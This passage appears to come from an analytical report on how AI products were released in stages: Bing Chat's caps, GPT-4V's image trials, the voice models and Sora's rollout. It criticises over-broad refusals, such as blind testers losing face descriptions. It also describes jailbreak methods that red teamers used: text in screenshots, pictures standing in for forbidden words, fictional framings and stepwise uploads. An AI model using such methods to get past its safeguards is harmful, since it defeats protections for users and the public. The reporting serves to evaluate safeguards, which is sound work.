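The first cap was far below the 15 questions at which Microsoft had seen trouble. Microsoft justified the cap in its next *The new Bing & Edge* post by noting that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. It did not give the more relevant figure, the share of conversations that reached 15 questions. That share must have been at least 1%, since 50 messages include more than 15 questions even if replies are counted, and it was probably a good deal higher. Mehdi described the bad conversations as "literally a handful" among a million testers. That may be right, because most long chats were presumably harmless, but he was counting only the cases Microsoft knew about.

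Users soon complained that the cap got in the way of ordinary searches, and Microsoft began to relax it after four days. It also added a setting for the tone of replies, from "Precise" to "Creative". When the cap rose to ten turns, Mehdi cited "steady progress with quality of experience" but gave no figures, according to Digital Trends (2023). Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023) dates the rise to 20 turns to the end of March. The cap was then above the length at which the problem had first appeared, so Microsoft was relying on other changes to prevent it. In February, Parakhin had described one of them, a new version of the model's instructions, as a prerequisite for longer sessions, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023). The chatbot also now ended the conversation when someone asked about its feelings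 or about Sydney.

The caps were a better tool than the waitlist for this fault because Microsoft could restrict only the feature causing trouble while it kept admitting people. It had a million testers within weeks. Microsoft could also raise or lower the limit quickly, though one cut, from eight turns per session back to six, was an accident caused by a software bug.

Microsoft ended the waitlist on 4 May, having already begun to admit some newcomers without a wait, as Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing* reported. It called the new phase an "Open Preview", but the service was in effect generally available, since anyone with a Microsoft account could use it. Microsoft said it opened access because of "tremendous customer adoption, engagement and feedback". Microsoft (2023) reported half a billion chats in 90 days and wrote that it had continued to add safeguards with OpenAI, but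 it did not say how often long conversations still went wrong.

Critics thought competition with Google and others had led Microsoft to launch Bing Chat too early. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told NPR that a company that tries to anticipate every interaction may take so long that rivals undercut it. He still thought Microsoft had not released Bing Chat responsibly, given how many people would use it.

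### Image input: blind testers, then developers

OpenAI took much longer to release image input. The first outside organisation to use it was Be My Eyes, a Danish company whose app lets blind people point their phone cameras at something and have a sighted volunteer describe it. Its new tool, Be My AI, sent the user's photograph to GPT-4 instead of to a volunteer. Unlike older image-recognition software, it let the user ask follow-up questions.

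| 2023 | Who could use image input |
|---|---|
| Early February | A small group of Be My Eyes employees |
| March to early August | Nearly 200 blind and low-vision testers |
| Summer | More than 1,000 developers over three months; some Bing users |
| September | 16,000 blind and low-vision testers |
| Late September | The public, gradually |

Most of what is known about these trials comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card*, dated 25 September 2023. GPT-4V is OpenAI's name for GPT-4 with image input. By September the Be My Eyes testers were requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day, or roughly one and a half each. Unlike many of DALL-E 2's first users, they had a practical need for the answers, and they used the tool for ordinary tasks such as reading menus. Deccan Herald reported in July that Jonathan Mosen, a blind chief executive in New Zealand, had used it to tell the shampoo from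 the conditioner in a hotel bathroom.

The testers found that the model could sound certain when it was wrong. One was told "very confidently" about a dish that was not on the menu, and Mosen got a description of a remote control that included buttons the remote did not have. Such errors are especially dangerous for someone who can't see the picture. OpenAI wrote that it made them noticeably less frequent and less severe during the trial, particularly when the model read printed text, but it gave no error rate for the start or end of the trial.

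Be My Eyes meanwhile grew more careful about how it presented the tool. In *Be My Eyes*, OpenAI's early account of the partnership, the app's chief technology officer said the model could recognise a tripping hazard. The page also mentions a user who had found their way through a railway system with the model's instructions. By September Be My Eyes was warning people not to rely on the tool for crossing the street, reading prescriptions or checking for allergens, and never to use it in place of a white cane or guide dog. Users could also switch immediately to a human volunteer to check a description.

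The developer trial was meant to show what a broader group would ask for. OpenAI sampled its traffic from July and August and found that 20% of prompts were general requests to explain or describe a picture, including questions such as "who is this?" It also found requests for medical diagnoses, treatment recommendations and advice on taking medicines. OpenAI looked specifically for attempts to solve captchas, the visual puzzles websites use to block automated programs. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist at Princeton, had already got the image tool to read one, and its reply included a statement that captchas exist to stop bots.

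### Names, traits and the dispute over faces

Without restrictions, GPT-4V could identify some people from photographs. Sandhini Agarwal said in July that it mainly recognised public figures, such as people with a Wikipedia page. It could identify Altman but not other OpenAI staff, and it might mistake one technology executive for another. OpenAI tested it with public photographs of celebrities and members of Congress, and with pictures of employees to represent private individuals. After OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests to identify people, it refused more than 98% of them and its accuracy fell to 0%.

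The score of zero shows that the model had almost stopped answering, but not that it could no longer recognise anyone. OpenAI's accuracy tests offered five possible answers, so guessing would be right about 20% of the time, and a model that guessed at fewer than 2% of the questions and left the rest unanswered would score at most 0.4%. Understanding AI's *We need to talk about facial recognition* found that the public version declined to name even famous people or to judge whether two photographs showed the same person. *GPT-4 Opens Its Eyes* reports that another early user still got the name Russell Crowe from a single frame of the film *Gladiator*.

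Even when the model did not know who someone was, it could make what OpenAI calls ungrounded inferences about them. These are conclusions that neither the picture nor the text supports, such as answers to "what job does she have?" or "who is more dangerous?" Red teamers found that early versions often relied on stereotypes when asked to choose between options and explain the choice. When a tester asked for advice for a woman in a picture, the model focused on her weight. OpenAI also had the model refuse most requests to state someone's race, age or similar traits, reasoning that even equally accurate answers for every group could harm some groups more than others.

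In OpenAI's tests after this training, the model refused every request for an ungrounded inference. The share of these refusals that were short and direct, as OpenAI wanted, rose from 7.5% to 50%, so half still fell short of that style at launch. A bigger gap in the evidence is that OpenAI didn't measure how often the model refused harmless requests. It tested refusals only on requests it considered risky, so a model that refused to discuss any picture of a person would also have scored 100%.

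Blind testers repeatedly told Be My Eyes that they wanted to know what people looked like, whether in person, in family photographs or on social media, and what their own faces looked like. But during the summer, Mosen's app stopped describing faces and gave him a message saying it had obscured them for privacy. He thought he should have the same information as a sighted person. The restriction was as broad as DALL-E 2's ban on uploading realistic faces the year before, but blind users had no easy way to replace the descriptions they lost.

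Be My Eyes publicly sided with its testers. Its *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces*, published on 18 September 2023, distinguished identifying people, which it agreed raised complicated legal issues, from basic description. A sighted person can see that a stranger is smiling without knowing the stranger's name. The distinction is sound, but it doesn't fully resolve OpenAI's difficulty, because a useful description of a face may well include the person's apparent age or mood, and OpenAI was worried about the model's comments on gender and emotional state as well as about names.

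A week later, OpenAI moved some way towards the testers' position, writing that it was designing a way for Be My Eyes to describe people's features without naming them. It left open whether blind people should get special treatment on identification, and whether a model should recognise historical figures such as Alan Turing. The testers had given OpenAI a good account of the safeguard's drawbacks, which red teamers looking for harmful answers would have been unlikely to report.

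### Locations, hidden instructions and medical scans

GPT-4V could also estimate where a photograph was taken. This can help people find a place they have seen in a picture, but it can also expose someone who does not want to be found. OpenAI tested the model on public collections of geographical images. It reported that the model usually could not narrow the location beyond the city, and concluded that someone was less likely to find a precise address with the model alone. But someone who already knew a person's employer or usual café would need less help finding them, and OpenAI did not include location among the requests about people that the model should refuse.

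Image input also gave users a new way to jailbreak the model. A filter that checks only typed text misses a forbidden question in an uploaded photograph. OpenAI measured this risk by converting a large set of known text jailbreaks into screenshots. It then added a step that extracts any writing from an uploaded image and checks it like typed text. After this change and further training, the model refused all the prohibited requests in a test set of screenshots.

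A user could also replace only the incriminating words, for example by inserting a picture of a knife where a sentence would say "kill". This is the reverse of DALL-E 2's visual synonyms. To prepare for such requests, OpenAI took its existing examples of harmful text requests and had GPT-4 choose the two most harmful short phrases in each. It replaced those phrases with pictures from the web, had people remove the poor substitutions, and trained the model to refuse the resulting requests. After this training, the model refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice, and the share of these refusals in the preferred short style rose from 44.4% to 72.2%.

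Hateful material was harder to handle. The model usually refused when someone named a well-known hate group, but sometimes wrote songs or poems praising a lesser-known one when shown its symbol. It recognised the medieval meaning of the Templar cross but not its adoption by modern American hate groups. OpenAI added refusals for some obvious cases and acknowledged that others remained.

GPT-4V was unreliable on medical images in a different way, because it could answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Red teamers with medical training found that it confused left and right. Doctors read a scan as if the patient were facing them, so the right side of the image is the patient's left, and a mistake can put a disease on the wrong side of the body. *GPT-4 Opens Its Eyes* describes tests in which Microsoft researchers got a correct diagnosis from a brain scan, but these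 were selected examples. OpenAI judged GPT-4V unfit for any medical function and published no accuracy rate for medical images. When it released the feature, it knew from the developer trial that people would ask about such images.

### What opened image input to the public

OpenAI said it delayed image input for safety reasons, and this is the best-documented explanation. Agarwal said in July that the company was still working out how to handle faces and other concerns before a wide release, and the system card describes the safeguards it then added. OpenAI also set and met a target of refusing 100% of the prohibited requests in screenshots. It had published no such numerical target for GPT-2 or DALL-E 2. But outsiders learned of this target only after OpenAI had met it, and it covered a single narrow risk. OpenAI evidently set no similar target for medical answers or hate symbols.

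Companies also had legal concerns about biometric data, but these explain the limits on faces better than the release date. Deccan Herald reported that companies need people's consent to use their faceprints in Illinois and Europe, and Be My Eyes wrote of "an emerging patchwork of national and international laws". Those laws were still in force at the September release, and OpenAI avoided much of the problem by having the model refuse to identify anyone.

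The evidence on computing capacity is second-hand. In May 2023 Altman met about 20 developers and company founders in London, and one of them, Raza Habib, published *OpenAI's plans according to Sam Altman*. According to Habib, OpenAI could not extend image input to everyone until it had more graphics processors, the chips that run its models, and it planned to do so in 2024. Kahn (2023), in *A blog post detailed a Sam Altman freakout*, reports that Habib's account was later taken down at OpenAI's request. The removal does not show that the account was wrong, and a chip shortage would also explain why few customers had received the longer text inputs OpenAI had announced in March. If Habib reported Altman accurately, OpenAI could not have opened image input to everyone that spring even with its safeguards finished. OpenAI released the feature at least three months ahead of this schedule, and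 did not say in anything it published whether it had found more chips or changed its priorities.

Competition could have affected OpenAI's timing. The Decoder suggested that the expected delay might give Google DeepMind a head start with Gemini, a model then in development. Microsoft had announced in May that Bing's chat would accept pictures, and in June the feature appeared without notice for Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania. By July other Bing users had it too, with a message that a "privacy blur" hid faces. No statement or internal document shows that any of this made OpenAI move faster. But with faces blurred, Microsoft was willing to let part of the public use image input two months before OpenAI did, so concerns about faces alone probably did not require OpenAI to hold back the whole feature until September.

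## Synthetic voices from 2023: Voice Engine withheld, GPT-4o's voice released

In September 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4's image input and added speech to ChatGPT. The speech came from Voice Engine, a model that can imitate a speaker from a 15-second recording. ChatGPT users could choose among five voices but could not add their own. Three years later, most of OpenAI's customers still can't copy a voice from a recording. In 2024, OpenAI demonstrated a second voice system, part of its new model GPT-4o, and paying subscribers had access to it a little over four months later.

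### One model, two kinds of access

OpenAI first developed Voice Engine in late 2022. It trained the model on recordings paired with transcripts, so that the model learned to predict the sounds a given speaker would make when reading a given text. *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (OpenAI, 2024) describes how the model generates speech by starting with random noise and removing it step by step until the result closely matches how the person in a sample recording would say the words. The model takes the sample as an input alongside the text and isn't retrained for each speaker, so anyone who can supply a recording can reproduce the voice.

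The main safeguard is therefore control over the samples. OpenAI supplied the samples for its preset voices itself. It found ChatGPT's five voices through a casting call that drew more than 400 submissions in under a week, according to OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024), and it promised to pay the actors for as long as its products used their voices. In November 2023 it offered developers six more preset voices through an API, each generated from an actor's 15-second sample. OpenAI withheld custom voices, for which the customer chooses the speaker, much as it had withheld GPT-4's image input while selling text access.

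### The preview of March 2024

OpenAI began testing custom voices privately in late 2023 and announced the preview on 29 March 2024, when about ten developers had access. Earlier that month it had told reporters that it would admit up to 100 through an application process, but The Japan Times reported that it scaled this back after hearing from policymakers, industry experts, educators and creative workers. OpenAI had widened access at each step of its earlier rollouts, but this time it shrank a planned phase before opening it.

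OpenAI's caution was understandable, because thousands of voters had received automated calls imitating President Biden's voice just before New Hampshire's presidential primary. In February the Federal Communications Commission made AI-generated voices in such calls illegal, as Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine* noted. OpenAI evidently still had commercial plans, since it had applied to register "Voice Engine" as a trademark ten days before the announcement.

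In OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), the company described five partners' uses:

- Age of Learning, an education company, made voice-overs and spoken replies to pupils.
- HeyGen, which makes video avatars, translated speakers' videos while keeping their voices. A French speaker's English came out with a French accent.
- Dimagi gave community health workers spoken feedback in languages including Swahili and Sheng, a mixed language popular in Kenya.
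- Livox offered people who cannot speak a less robotic voice for their communication devices.
- Doctors at the Norman Prince Neurosciences Institute restored the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour. They used the sound from a video she had made for a school project.

The last case is the best argument for cloning from a short sample, because a patient who has already lost her speech can't record hours of it in a studio. Age of Learning, Dimagi and Livox mostly needed a wider range of natural voices, which does not always require copying a particular person.

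Partners had to get explicit, informed consent from the original speaker and tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated. They could not impersonate anyone without consent or a legal right, or let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI watermarked the audio so it could trace recordings back to the model, and monitored how partners used the system.

OpenAI presented the post as "lessons" from the preview but reported almost no findings. It did not state how many voices the partners had made, whether anyone had broken the rules, or whether the watermark survived compression or re-recording. Its June post added technical background but no results. The GPT-3 preview, by contrast, had led OpenAI to report kinds of misuse it had not expected. Ten vetted companies with reputations to protect were unlikely to misuse custom voices in unexpected ways, so this preview could show how the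 voices were useful but little about how strangers would abuse them.

OpenAI did set out what it thought should come before a wide release. Any service of this kind, it wrote, should verify that the original speaker is knowingly adding their voice, and should keep a "no-go voice list" to block voices too similar to those of prominent people. It also encouraged four changes in society: 

1. banks and others should stop using voices to verify customers' identities
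2. policymakers should explore ways to protect people's voices
3. the public should learn what AI can do, including that it can deceive them
4. developers should speed up work on tracing where audio and video came from

### GPT-4o's voice: a demonstration, then a delay

OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Until then, ChatGPT had used Voice Engine to read out text that another model had written. GPT-4o uses a single neural network to take in and produce audio. It could reply in about a third of a second on average, roughly as fast as a person, and users could interrupt it.

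OpenAI promised subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, its paid plan, an alpha (an early test version) "in the coming weeks". In late June it postponed the alpha by a month. In a statement reproduced by 9to5Google (2024), OpenAI said it still had to improve the model's ability to detect and refuse certain content, improve the user experience, and prepare its infrastructure to serve millions of people without slowing the replies. It did not indicate which of these caused the delay.

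OpenAI began the alpha with a small group at the end of July and extended the feature to Plus subscribers generally in late September. During the alpha, OpenAI instructed the model not to sing at all because it might reproduce copyrighted music.

### What four rounds of red teaming found

More than 100 outside red teamers from 29 countries, who together spoke 45 languages, tested GPT-4o from early March to late June. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), published on 8 August, divides their work into four phases.

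| Phase | Testers | Version of the model | How they used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early, still in development | Single exchanges in audio and text |
| 2 | 30 | Early safeguards added | Images as input; some longer conversations |
| 3 | 65 | Improved safeguards | Images as output too; longer conversations |
| 4 | 65 | Final candidates | Live conversation in the iPhone app |

Only the last group used the model as customers would, and it finished in late June, when OpenAI had first planned to start the alpha. The original schedule would have left OpenAI little or no time to act on this group's findings.

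GPT-4o occasionally imitated the person talking to it without being asked. In one recording, the model exclaims "No!" and then continues the sentence in a voice much like the red teamer's. OpenAI was withholding Voice Engine, which could copy a voice from a short sample, but GPT-4o was doing something similar by accident.

OpenAI linked some of these cases to very short, often inaudible messages from the user, which occur when someone coughs or talks in a noisy place such as a car. Spoken conversations also have more turns than written ones, and more of those turns are cut off or malformed. OpenAI did not say so, but the model probably sometimes misidentified whose turn it was and continued the user's speech instead of answering it.

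Automated tests would have been poor at finding the imitations. OpenAI had used Voice Engine to turn its existing written tests into many spoken ones. It acknowledged that this speech might not capture background noise or people talking over each other, which are close to the conditions in which the imitations occurred. Red teamers also saw signs that noise, echoes and interruptions weakened the model's other safeguards. OpenAI called this evidence anecdotal and said its remedies for the problem were still undeveloped.

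To deal with the imitations, OpenAI trained GPT-4o on examples in its preset voices and added a classifier that checks the audio as the model produces it. If the voice does not match the chosen preset, the system blocks the audio and ends the conversation. OpenAI reported that the classifier caught 100% of "meaningful deviations" in its internal tests, but did not define "meaningful". Its recall, the share of wrong voices it caught, was 1.0 in both English and a sample of about 20 other languages. Its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in the other languages.

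A precision of 0.96 sounds as if false positives would be rare, but that depends on how common the fault is. Suppose that half the conversations in OpenAI's test contained a wrong voice. For every 1,000 correct alarms there would then be

1,000 ÷ 0.96 − 1,000 ≈ 42

false ones, from 1,000 normal conversations. If in ordinary use only one conversation in 1,000 contained a wrong voice, the same classifier would cut off about 42 people for no reason for each imitation it stopped. OpenAI did not publish the mix in its test, so the real number could be much lower. It did acknowledge that the system disconnected more conversations than necessary in languages other than English. Recordings from the red teamers had helped it notice the classifier's uneven performance across languages.

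OpenAI also measured how GPT-4o handled harmless requests, which it had not done for GPT-4's image input. GPT-4o is supposed to refuse to identify people by their voices but to answer harmless requests to name the speaker of a famous quotation. Between an early version and the released one, correct refusals rose from 83% to 98%, and correct answers about quotations rose from 70% to 83%.

The results on forbidden content are harder to interpret, because OpenAI published two different sets with the same date. The web version of OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that 100% of the model's spoken answers were safe and that it avoided refusing harmless requests 91% of the time. The PDF version gives 93% and 82%, so by its figures 7% of the spoken answers in these tests were unsafe.

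### The dispute over "Sky"

In the demonstration, one of ChatGPT's five voices, Sky, reminded many listeners of Scarlett Johansson, who had played an AI assistant in the 2013 film *Her*. Altman had encouraged the comparison by posting the word "her". Johansson then disclosed that she had turned down Altman's request to license her voice, and alleged that OpenAI had copied it anyway. OpenAI stopped using Sky on 19 May, six days after the demonstration.

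The evidence suggests that OpenAI did not deliberately copy Johansson's voice. It issued its casting call in May 2023 and recorded the actors in June and July, before Altman first spoke to Johansson on 11 September. The Washington Post interviewed people who took part in the casting and examined documents and recordings. Its report, published in The Spokesman-Review as *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show*, found that OpenAI had hired a different actor months before contacting Johansson, and that the actor's natural voice sounded identical to Sky.

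Analyses disagree on how similar Sky's voice is to Scarlett Johansson's. At NPR's request, researchers at Arizona State University used several AI models to compare Sky with about 600 professional actresses. Connecticut Public's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024) reports that Johansson was closer to Sky than 98% of the others. About a dozen were at least as close, and the models often rated Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell as more similar. Another analyst found no match, according to IT Brew's *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match between Scarlett Johansson’s real voice* (2024).

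OpenAI's legal position was weaker than this suggests. In the 1980s, Ford hired an impersonator after the singer Bette Midler refused to appear in its advertisements, and Midler sued and won. Mark Humphrey, an intellectual property lawyer, told the Post that a jury would probably have to decide whether people could identify Sky's voice as Johansson's, and that Altman's post and his approaches to Johansson counted against OpenAI. Altman had contacted her team again on 10 May, three days before the demonstration.

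The dispute over Sky arose from OpenAI's choice of voice and the way Altman promoted it, so red teaming could not have prevented it. The testers were looking for ways to make GPT-4o misbehave, and the output classifier checked that it kept to an approved voice, which Sky was. A longer trial would probably not have helped either, because Sky had already been in public use for eight months.

The no-go list that OpenAI had proposed in March would have come closest to a suitable check if OpenAI had applied it to its own voices. But the Arizona results suggest that such a list would be hard to run. A threshold strict enough to reject Sky for resembling Johansson might also have rejected it for resembling Hathaway or Russell, and might have rejected many other actors' ordinary speaking voices. The woman who voiced Sky said in a statement that the backlash at times "feels personal being that it's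 just my natural voice".

### A phase with an exit, and a preview without one

When OpenAI postponed the alpha of GPT-4o's voice feature, it said all Plus subscribers would get the feature in the fall, with exact timing dependent on "meeting our high safety and reliability bar", as quoted in TechRadar's *ChatGPT fans are furious as OpenAI delays rollout of next-gen Voice Mode*. This was a weak condition for ending the alpha, because OpenAI never published the bar and was the only judge of whether it had been met. Still, subscribers knew who would get access and roughly when, and OpenAI had to explain why it missed its June date.

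Voice Engine's preview had nothing comparable. OpenAI wrote that it would decide "whether and how to deploy this technology at scale", and gave no date. It could build the speaker check and the no-go list itself, but it set no standard for either. The four social changes depended mostly on other people. Some banks will presumably use voice checks for years, and there is no obvious point at which the public counts as educated about AI. Without a clear test for whether such conditions have been met, a preview can continue indefinitely without anyone having to defend the decision.

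OpenAI could have committed to publish its findings on Voice Engine after a year, or to report on how well a speaker check worked, without promising a release. Leaving the release undecided had some merit, because a developer that has promised a date may release a product before it is ready, and OpenAI was honest that it might never release Voice Engine.

### Custom voices in late 2026

OpenAI eventually widened access without announcing that the preview had ended. In December 2025 it advertised "broader access" to a product called Custom Voices. *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) said the product remained limited to eligible customers "to ensure safe use of this technology". In October 2026 OpenAI still told developers to contact its sales team if they wanted to copy a voice from a recording.

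An approved customer must upload two recordings. In one, the speaker reads a fixed sentence of consent in one of 16 languages, and the upload fails if the speaker changes any of the wording. The other is the voice sample, which can be up to a minute long. The voices in the two recordings must match. This is the speaker check OpenAI called for in 2024. OpenAI does not mention a no-go list in its instructions for developers.

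All API customers can create a different kind of custom voice by describing it in words, such as "a calm, reassuring adult voice". These voices work with GPT-Live, which replaced ChatGPT's earlier voice mode in July 2026. At that time, 150 million people a week were using voice, according to Gizchina's *ChatGPT’s ‘smartest voice model ever’ is rolling out to everyone* (2026). OpenAI forbids descriptions that ask for a named person's voice. It was sensible to divide the capability again by separating described voices from copied ones, since several of the 2024 partners had wanted a variety of voices more than a copy of a particular one, and a described voice needs no recording of a real speaker.

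When OpenAI announced its preview, rival start-ups were already selling voice cloning, some of it to the general public, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI holds back public release of tech that can clone someone’s voice* (2024). During the Sky dispute, a software engineer, Peter Marreck, used one such service, ElevenLabs, to clone Johansson's voice and compare it with OpenAI's. By 2026 larger companies offered voice cloning too. Constantin (2026) reports in *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them* that Google's Gemini 3.8 speech models copy a voice from 30 seconds of audio after a consent check. xAI accepts clips of up to two minutes.

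People can also clone voices on their own computers. In *Custom Voices With Qwen3-TTS*, Ronacher (2026) describes looking for a narrator for a game he was making with his children. He tried a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that needs only a few seconds of audio, and gave it 28 seconds of one of his own conference talks. Someone running such a model at home can skip the consent check.

Withholding Voice Engine did little to keep voice cloning from people who wanted it. With GPT-2, OpenAI had gained about six months before others published a comparable model, but competitors were already selling voice cloning before the Voice Engine preview became public. OpenAI may have prevented some casual misuse by keeping a cloning button out of ChatGPT, which had far more users than any start-up's service. That was probably the main benefit, but nobody has measured it. The delay also gave OpenAI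 time to build its consent check, though a good enough clone made with another company's tool might pass it by reading the consent sentence.

Some of the drawbacks fell on the people OpenAI had used to show what the technology was for. Salama promoted Custom Voices as a way for organisations to speak to customers in a "unique brand voice", and each organisation can make at most 20 voices from recordings. That is plenty for a company's telephone line, but a hospital that wanted to give patients back their own voices could do so for only 20 of them unless OpenAI made an exception.

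## Sora from 2024 to 2026: artists, invitations and videos of real people

OpenAI announced Sora, a model that makes short videos from written descriptions, in February 2024. It gave access first to testers and artists, then to paying subscribers, and then, with a second version of the model, to people with invitations. It closed Sora in April 2026. Because Sora could also animate a photograph, OpenAI had to decide when to let users work from pictures of real people, as it had with face uploads to DALL-E 2.

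| Start | Who had access | Pictures of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Red teamers and selected artists | Artists tried the feature and valued it |
| December 2024 | Adult ChatGPT subscribers in most countries | Uploads for a small pilot group only |
| September 2025 | Invited users in the US and Canada (Sora 2) | Uploads of photorealistic people restricted |
| Late October 2025 | For a limited time, anyone in four countries | Uploads of pets and objects allowed, but not of people |
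| March 2026 | As before | Uploads allowed if the user attested consent |

### Testers and artists in 2024

Red teamers first tested Sora in early 2024, without the safeguards the product would later have. Outside testers in nine countries tried the product from September into December, while OpenAI was still building those safeguards. They tested more than 15,000 generations, according to OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), whose acknowledgments list 20 individuals and the company Scale AI.

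The testers found that a medical, science fiction or fantasy setting weakened the safeguards against sexual content. They also used metaphors and tried many phrasings to learn which words set off a refusal. Testers also worked in steps, uploading the most worrying video Sora had made so far as the starting point for the next, until they reached forbidden content that no single request would produce. Sora's editing tools could also turn a harmless upload into sexual, violent or deceptive material. In response, OpenAI tightened its filters and set stricter thresholds for uploaded images than for text.

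The artists used the model far more, with more than 300 people in over 60 countries making more than 500,000 requests over nine months, roughly 1,700 each. OpenAI added some of this material to the tests for its filters. It also concluded that artists needed more freedom with sensitive subjects than ChatGPT allowed. When artists complained that the visible watermark got in the way of their work, OpenAI let paying users download videos without it. Those files still carried metadata identifying Sora as the source, which viewers don't normally see.

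Red teamers therefore gave OpenAI reasons to tighten the safeguards, while artists gave it reasons to relax them. OpenAI needed to hear from both groups, but people who might appear in a deceptive video without a watermark had no comparable part in the preview.

### The artists' protest

In November 2024 some of the artists posted a tool on Hugging Face that let anyone use Sora. OpenAI shut it down after about three hours (Tangermann, *OpenAI’s Super-Powerful “Sora” AI Video Generator Appears to Have Leaked*). The press called this a leak, but unlike the Stable Diffusion leak, it did not expose the model's weights, so OpenAI could end it by cutting off access. It cut off every artist in the programme, including those who had not taken part.

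In an open letter, the artists said OpenAI had promised to make them "early testers, red teamers, and creative partners", but that hundreds of them were finding bugs and giving feedback without pay for a company worth $150 billion. A few would win a competition to have their films screened, for minimal compensation. They also said OpenAI had to approve every video before they could share it. They concluded that the programme was mainly about publicity, and accused OpenAI of "art washing", or using artists to make its product look good.

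OpenAI replied that taking part was voluntary and nobody had to use the tool or give feedback. It told Tom's Guide, in *OpenAI's AI video generator Sora was leaked in 'artist protest'*, that hundreds of artists had shaped Sora's development and that it would support them with free access, grants and events. The article's author thought testers should save their criticism until a product is public, when others can judge it too.

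OpenAI's reply was reasonable on pay, since the artists had agreed to take part and got free use of an expensive tool. But the system card later confirmed that OpenAI had used their work for testing, which supports the complaint that they were doing more than enjoying early access. The reply also did not address the approval rule. A developer has good reason to keep an unfinished model's dangerous outputs from spreading. But if it also decides which ordinary videos people can show, outsiders see only the ones it likes and learn little from the preview about the model's faults.

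### The December launch and its filters

On 9 December 2024 OpenAI opened a faster version, Sora Turbo, to ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers aged 18 or over. A Plus subscriber could make up to 50 low-resolution videos a month. So many people tried to join on the first day that OpenAI temporarily stopped creating accounts, according to AP's *OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people* (2024). Sora was available wherever ChatGPT was, except in the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, which OpenAI said it was working to add.

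In *Sora is here* (2024), OpenAI gave an unusual reason for releasing the technology at that point, which was "to give society time to explore its possibilities" and to develop norms and safeguards. The company was arguing for an early release rather than claiming that the safeguards were ready. Speed probably mattered too. Tangermann had suggested in November that the huge amount of computing video needed might be delaying the release, and Turbo was significantly faster than the February model. Tom's Guide also noted that rivals such as Kling and Runway had begun to catch up.

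Users could make videos of invented people by describing them in words, but only a small group of testers could upload a picture of a real person. AP overstated the restriction when it reported that most users could not make videos of people. OpenAI said it would watch how the testers used the feature and extend it as its protections against deepfakes improved. The pilot excluded pictures of children.

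OpenAI published test results for three of the filters:

| Filter | Test material | Forbidden items caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children in images | Nearly 5,000 images, 1,589 of them realistic pictures of children | 97.86% | 80.95% |
| Nudity and suggestive content | About 200 items that broke the rules | 97.59% | Not published |
| Deceptive election content | About 500 synthetic prompts | 98.23% | 88.80% |

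The nudity figure combines a check on the request with a check on the finished video. The first check alone caught 97.25%, so the second added a third of a percentage point. In a test of about 200 items, that is roughly one video, too few to show whether the second check works. OpenAI needed to know whether it did, because the red teamers had just shown that indirect wording could get past the first check.

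Most of the false positives for children were cartoons and other fictitious images of children, which OpenAI meant to allow. The filter also misclassified 36 of 1,370 realistic adults as children. That is an accuracy of 97.37%, but the system card lists 99.28% for realistic adults and 97.37% for fictitious adults. OpenAI seems to have swapped the two figures. Going by the counts, the filter wrongly flagged realistic adults almost four times as often as the printed accuracy implies.

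A filter for election content can look for signs that someone means to deceive, but the deception often lies in how people present a video afterwards. OpenAI gave the example of a protest scene, which is legitimate as fiction but becomes disinformation when someone passes it off as a real event. OpenAI considered it neither practical nor advisable to block everything that could mislead in this way, so it relied on watermarks, metadata and an internal tool for tracing videos back to Sora. The card gives no catch rate for the filter against misuse of people's likenesses, and such misuse became a much bigger concern with Sora 2.

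### Sora 2 and its invitations

OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, in a new iPhone app where people could post videos, watch other people's and alter them. The new model added sound and showed people and objects moving more realistically. The main attraction was the "cameo". A user recorded a short video of themselves speaking, and Sora could then put their face and voice into any scene. The user decided who else could use the cameo, could see every video made with it, including drafts, and could withdraw permission. OpenAI later renamed cameos "characters".

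OpenAI's staff had used the app for a week before it opened in the United States and Canada. Invitations were to go first to heavy users of the original Sora and to Pro subscribers, then to Plus and Team subscribers, and eventually to everyone, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025). Engadget's *OpenAI's Sora app is real but you'll need an invite* reported that each person who got in could invite four friends.

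OpenAI gave two reasons for using invitations. Its *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) lists "limited invitations" among the steps it was taking to deploy the model safely. In *Sora 2 is here* (2025), published the same day, OpenAI wrote that the app needed invitations "to make sure you come in with your friends". Safety is a reason to keep the group small, but a social app gains from quickly adding people who know each other.

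Red teamers supplied thousands of prompts for testing the new safeguards. The share of unsafe material the system blocked ranged from 95.1% for violence and gore to 99.7% for self-harm. It let through between 94.6% and 99.1% of harmless material, a measure missing from the 2024 nudity test. The published categories also covered sexual content, extremism and political persuasion, but not copyrighted characters or dead public figures. One category covered sexual content using someone's likeness, but none covered using a likeness without consent in an otherwise harmless video.

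### What users made in the first three weeks

Copyrighted characters appeared immediately. OpenAI had left owners to request their removal, and Cartoon Brew listed *Dragon Ball Z*, *Rick and Morty* and *SpongeBob SquarePants* among the shows affected. Talent agencies and studios told their clients to opt out, and lawyers predicted lawsuits. Within days, Altman announced in *Sora update #1* that owners would get more detailed control, "similar to the opt-in model for likeness", including the power to ban a character's use entirely.

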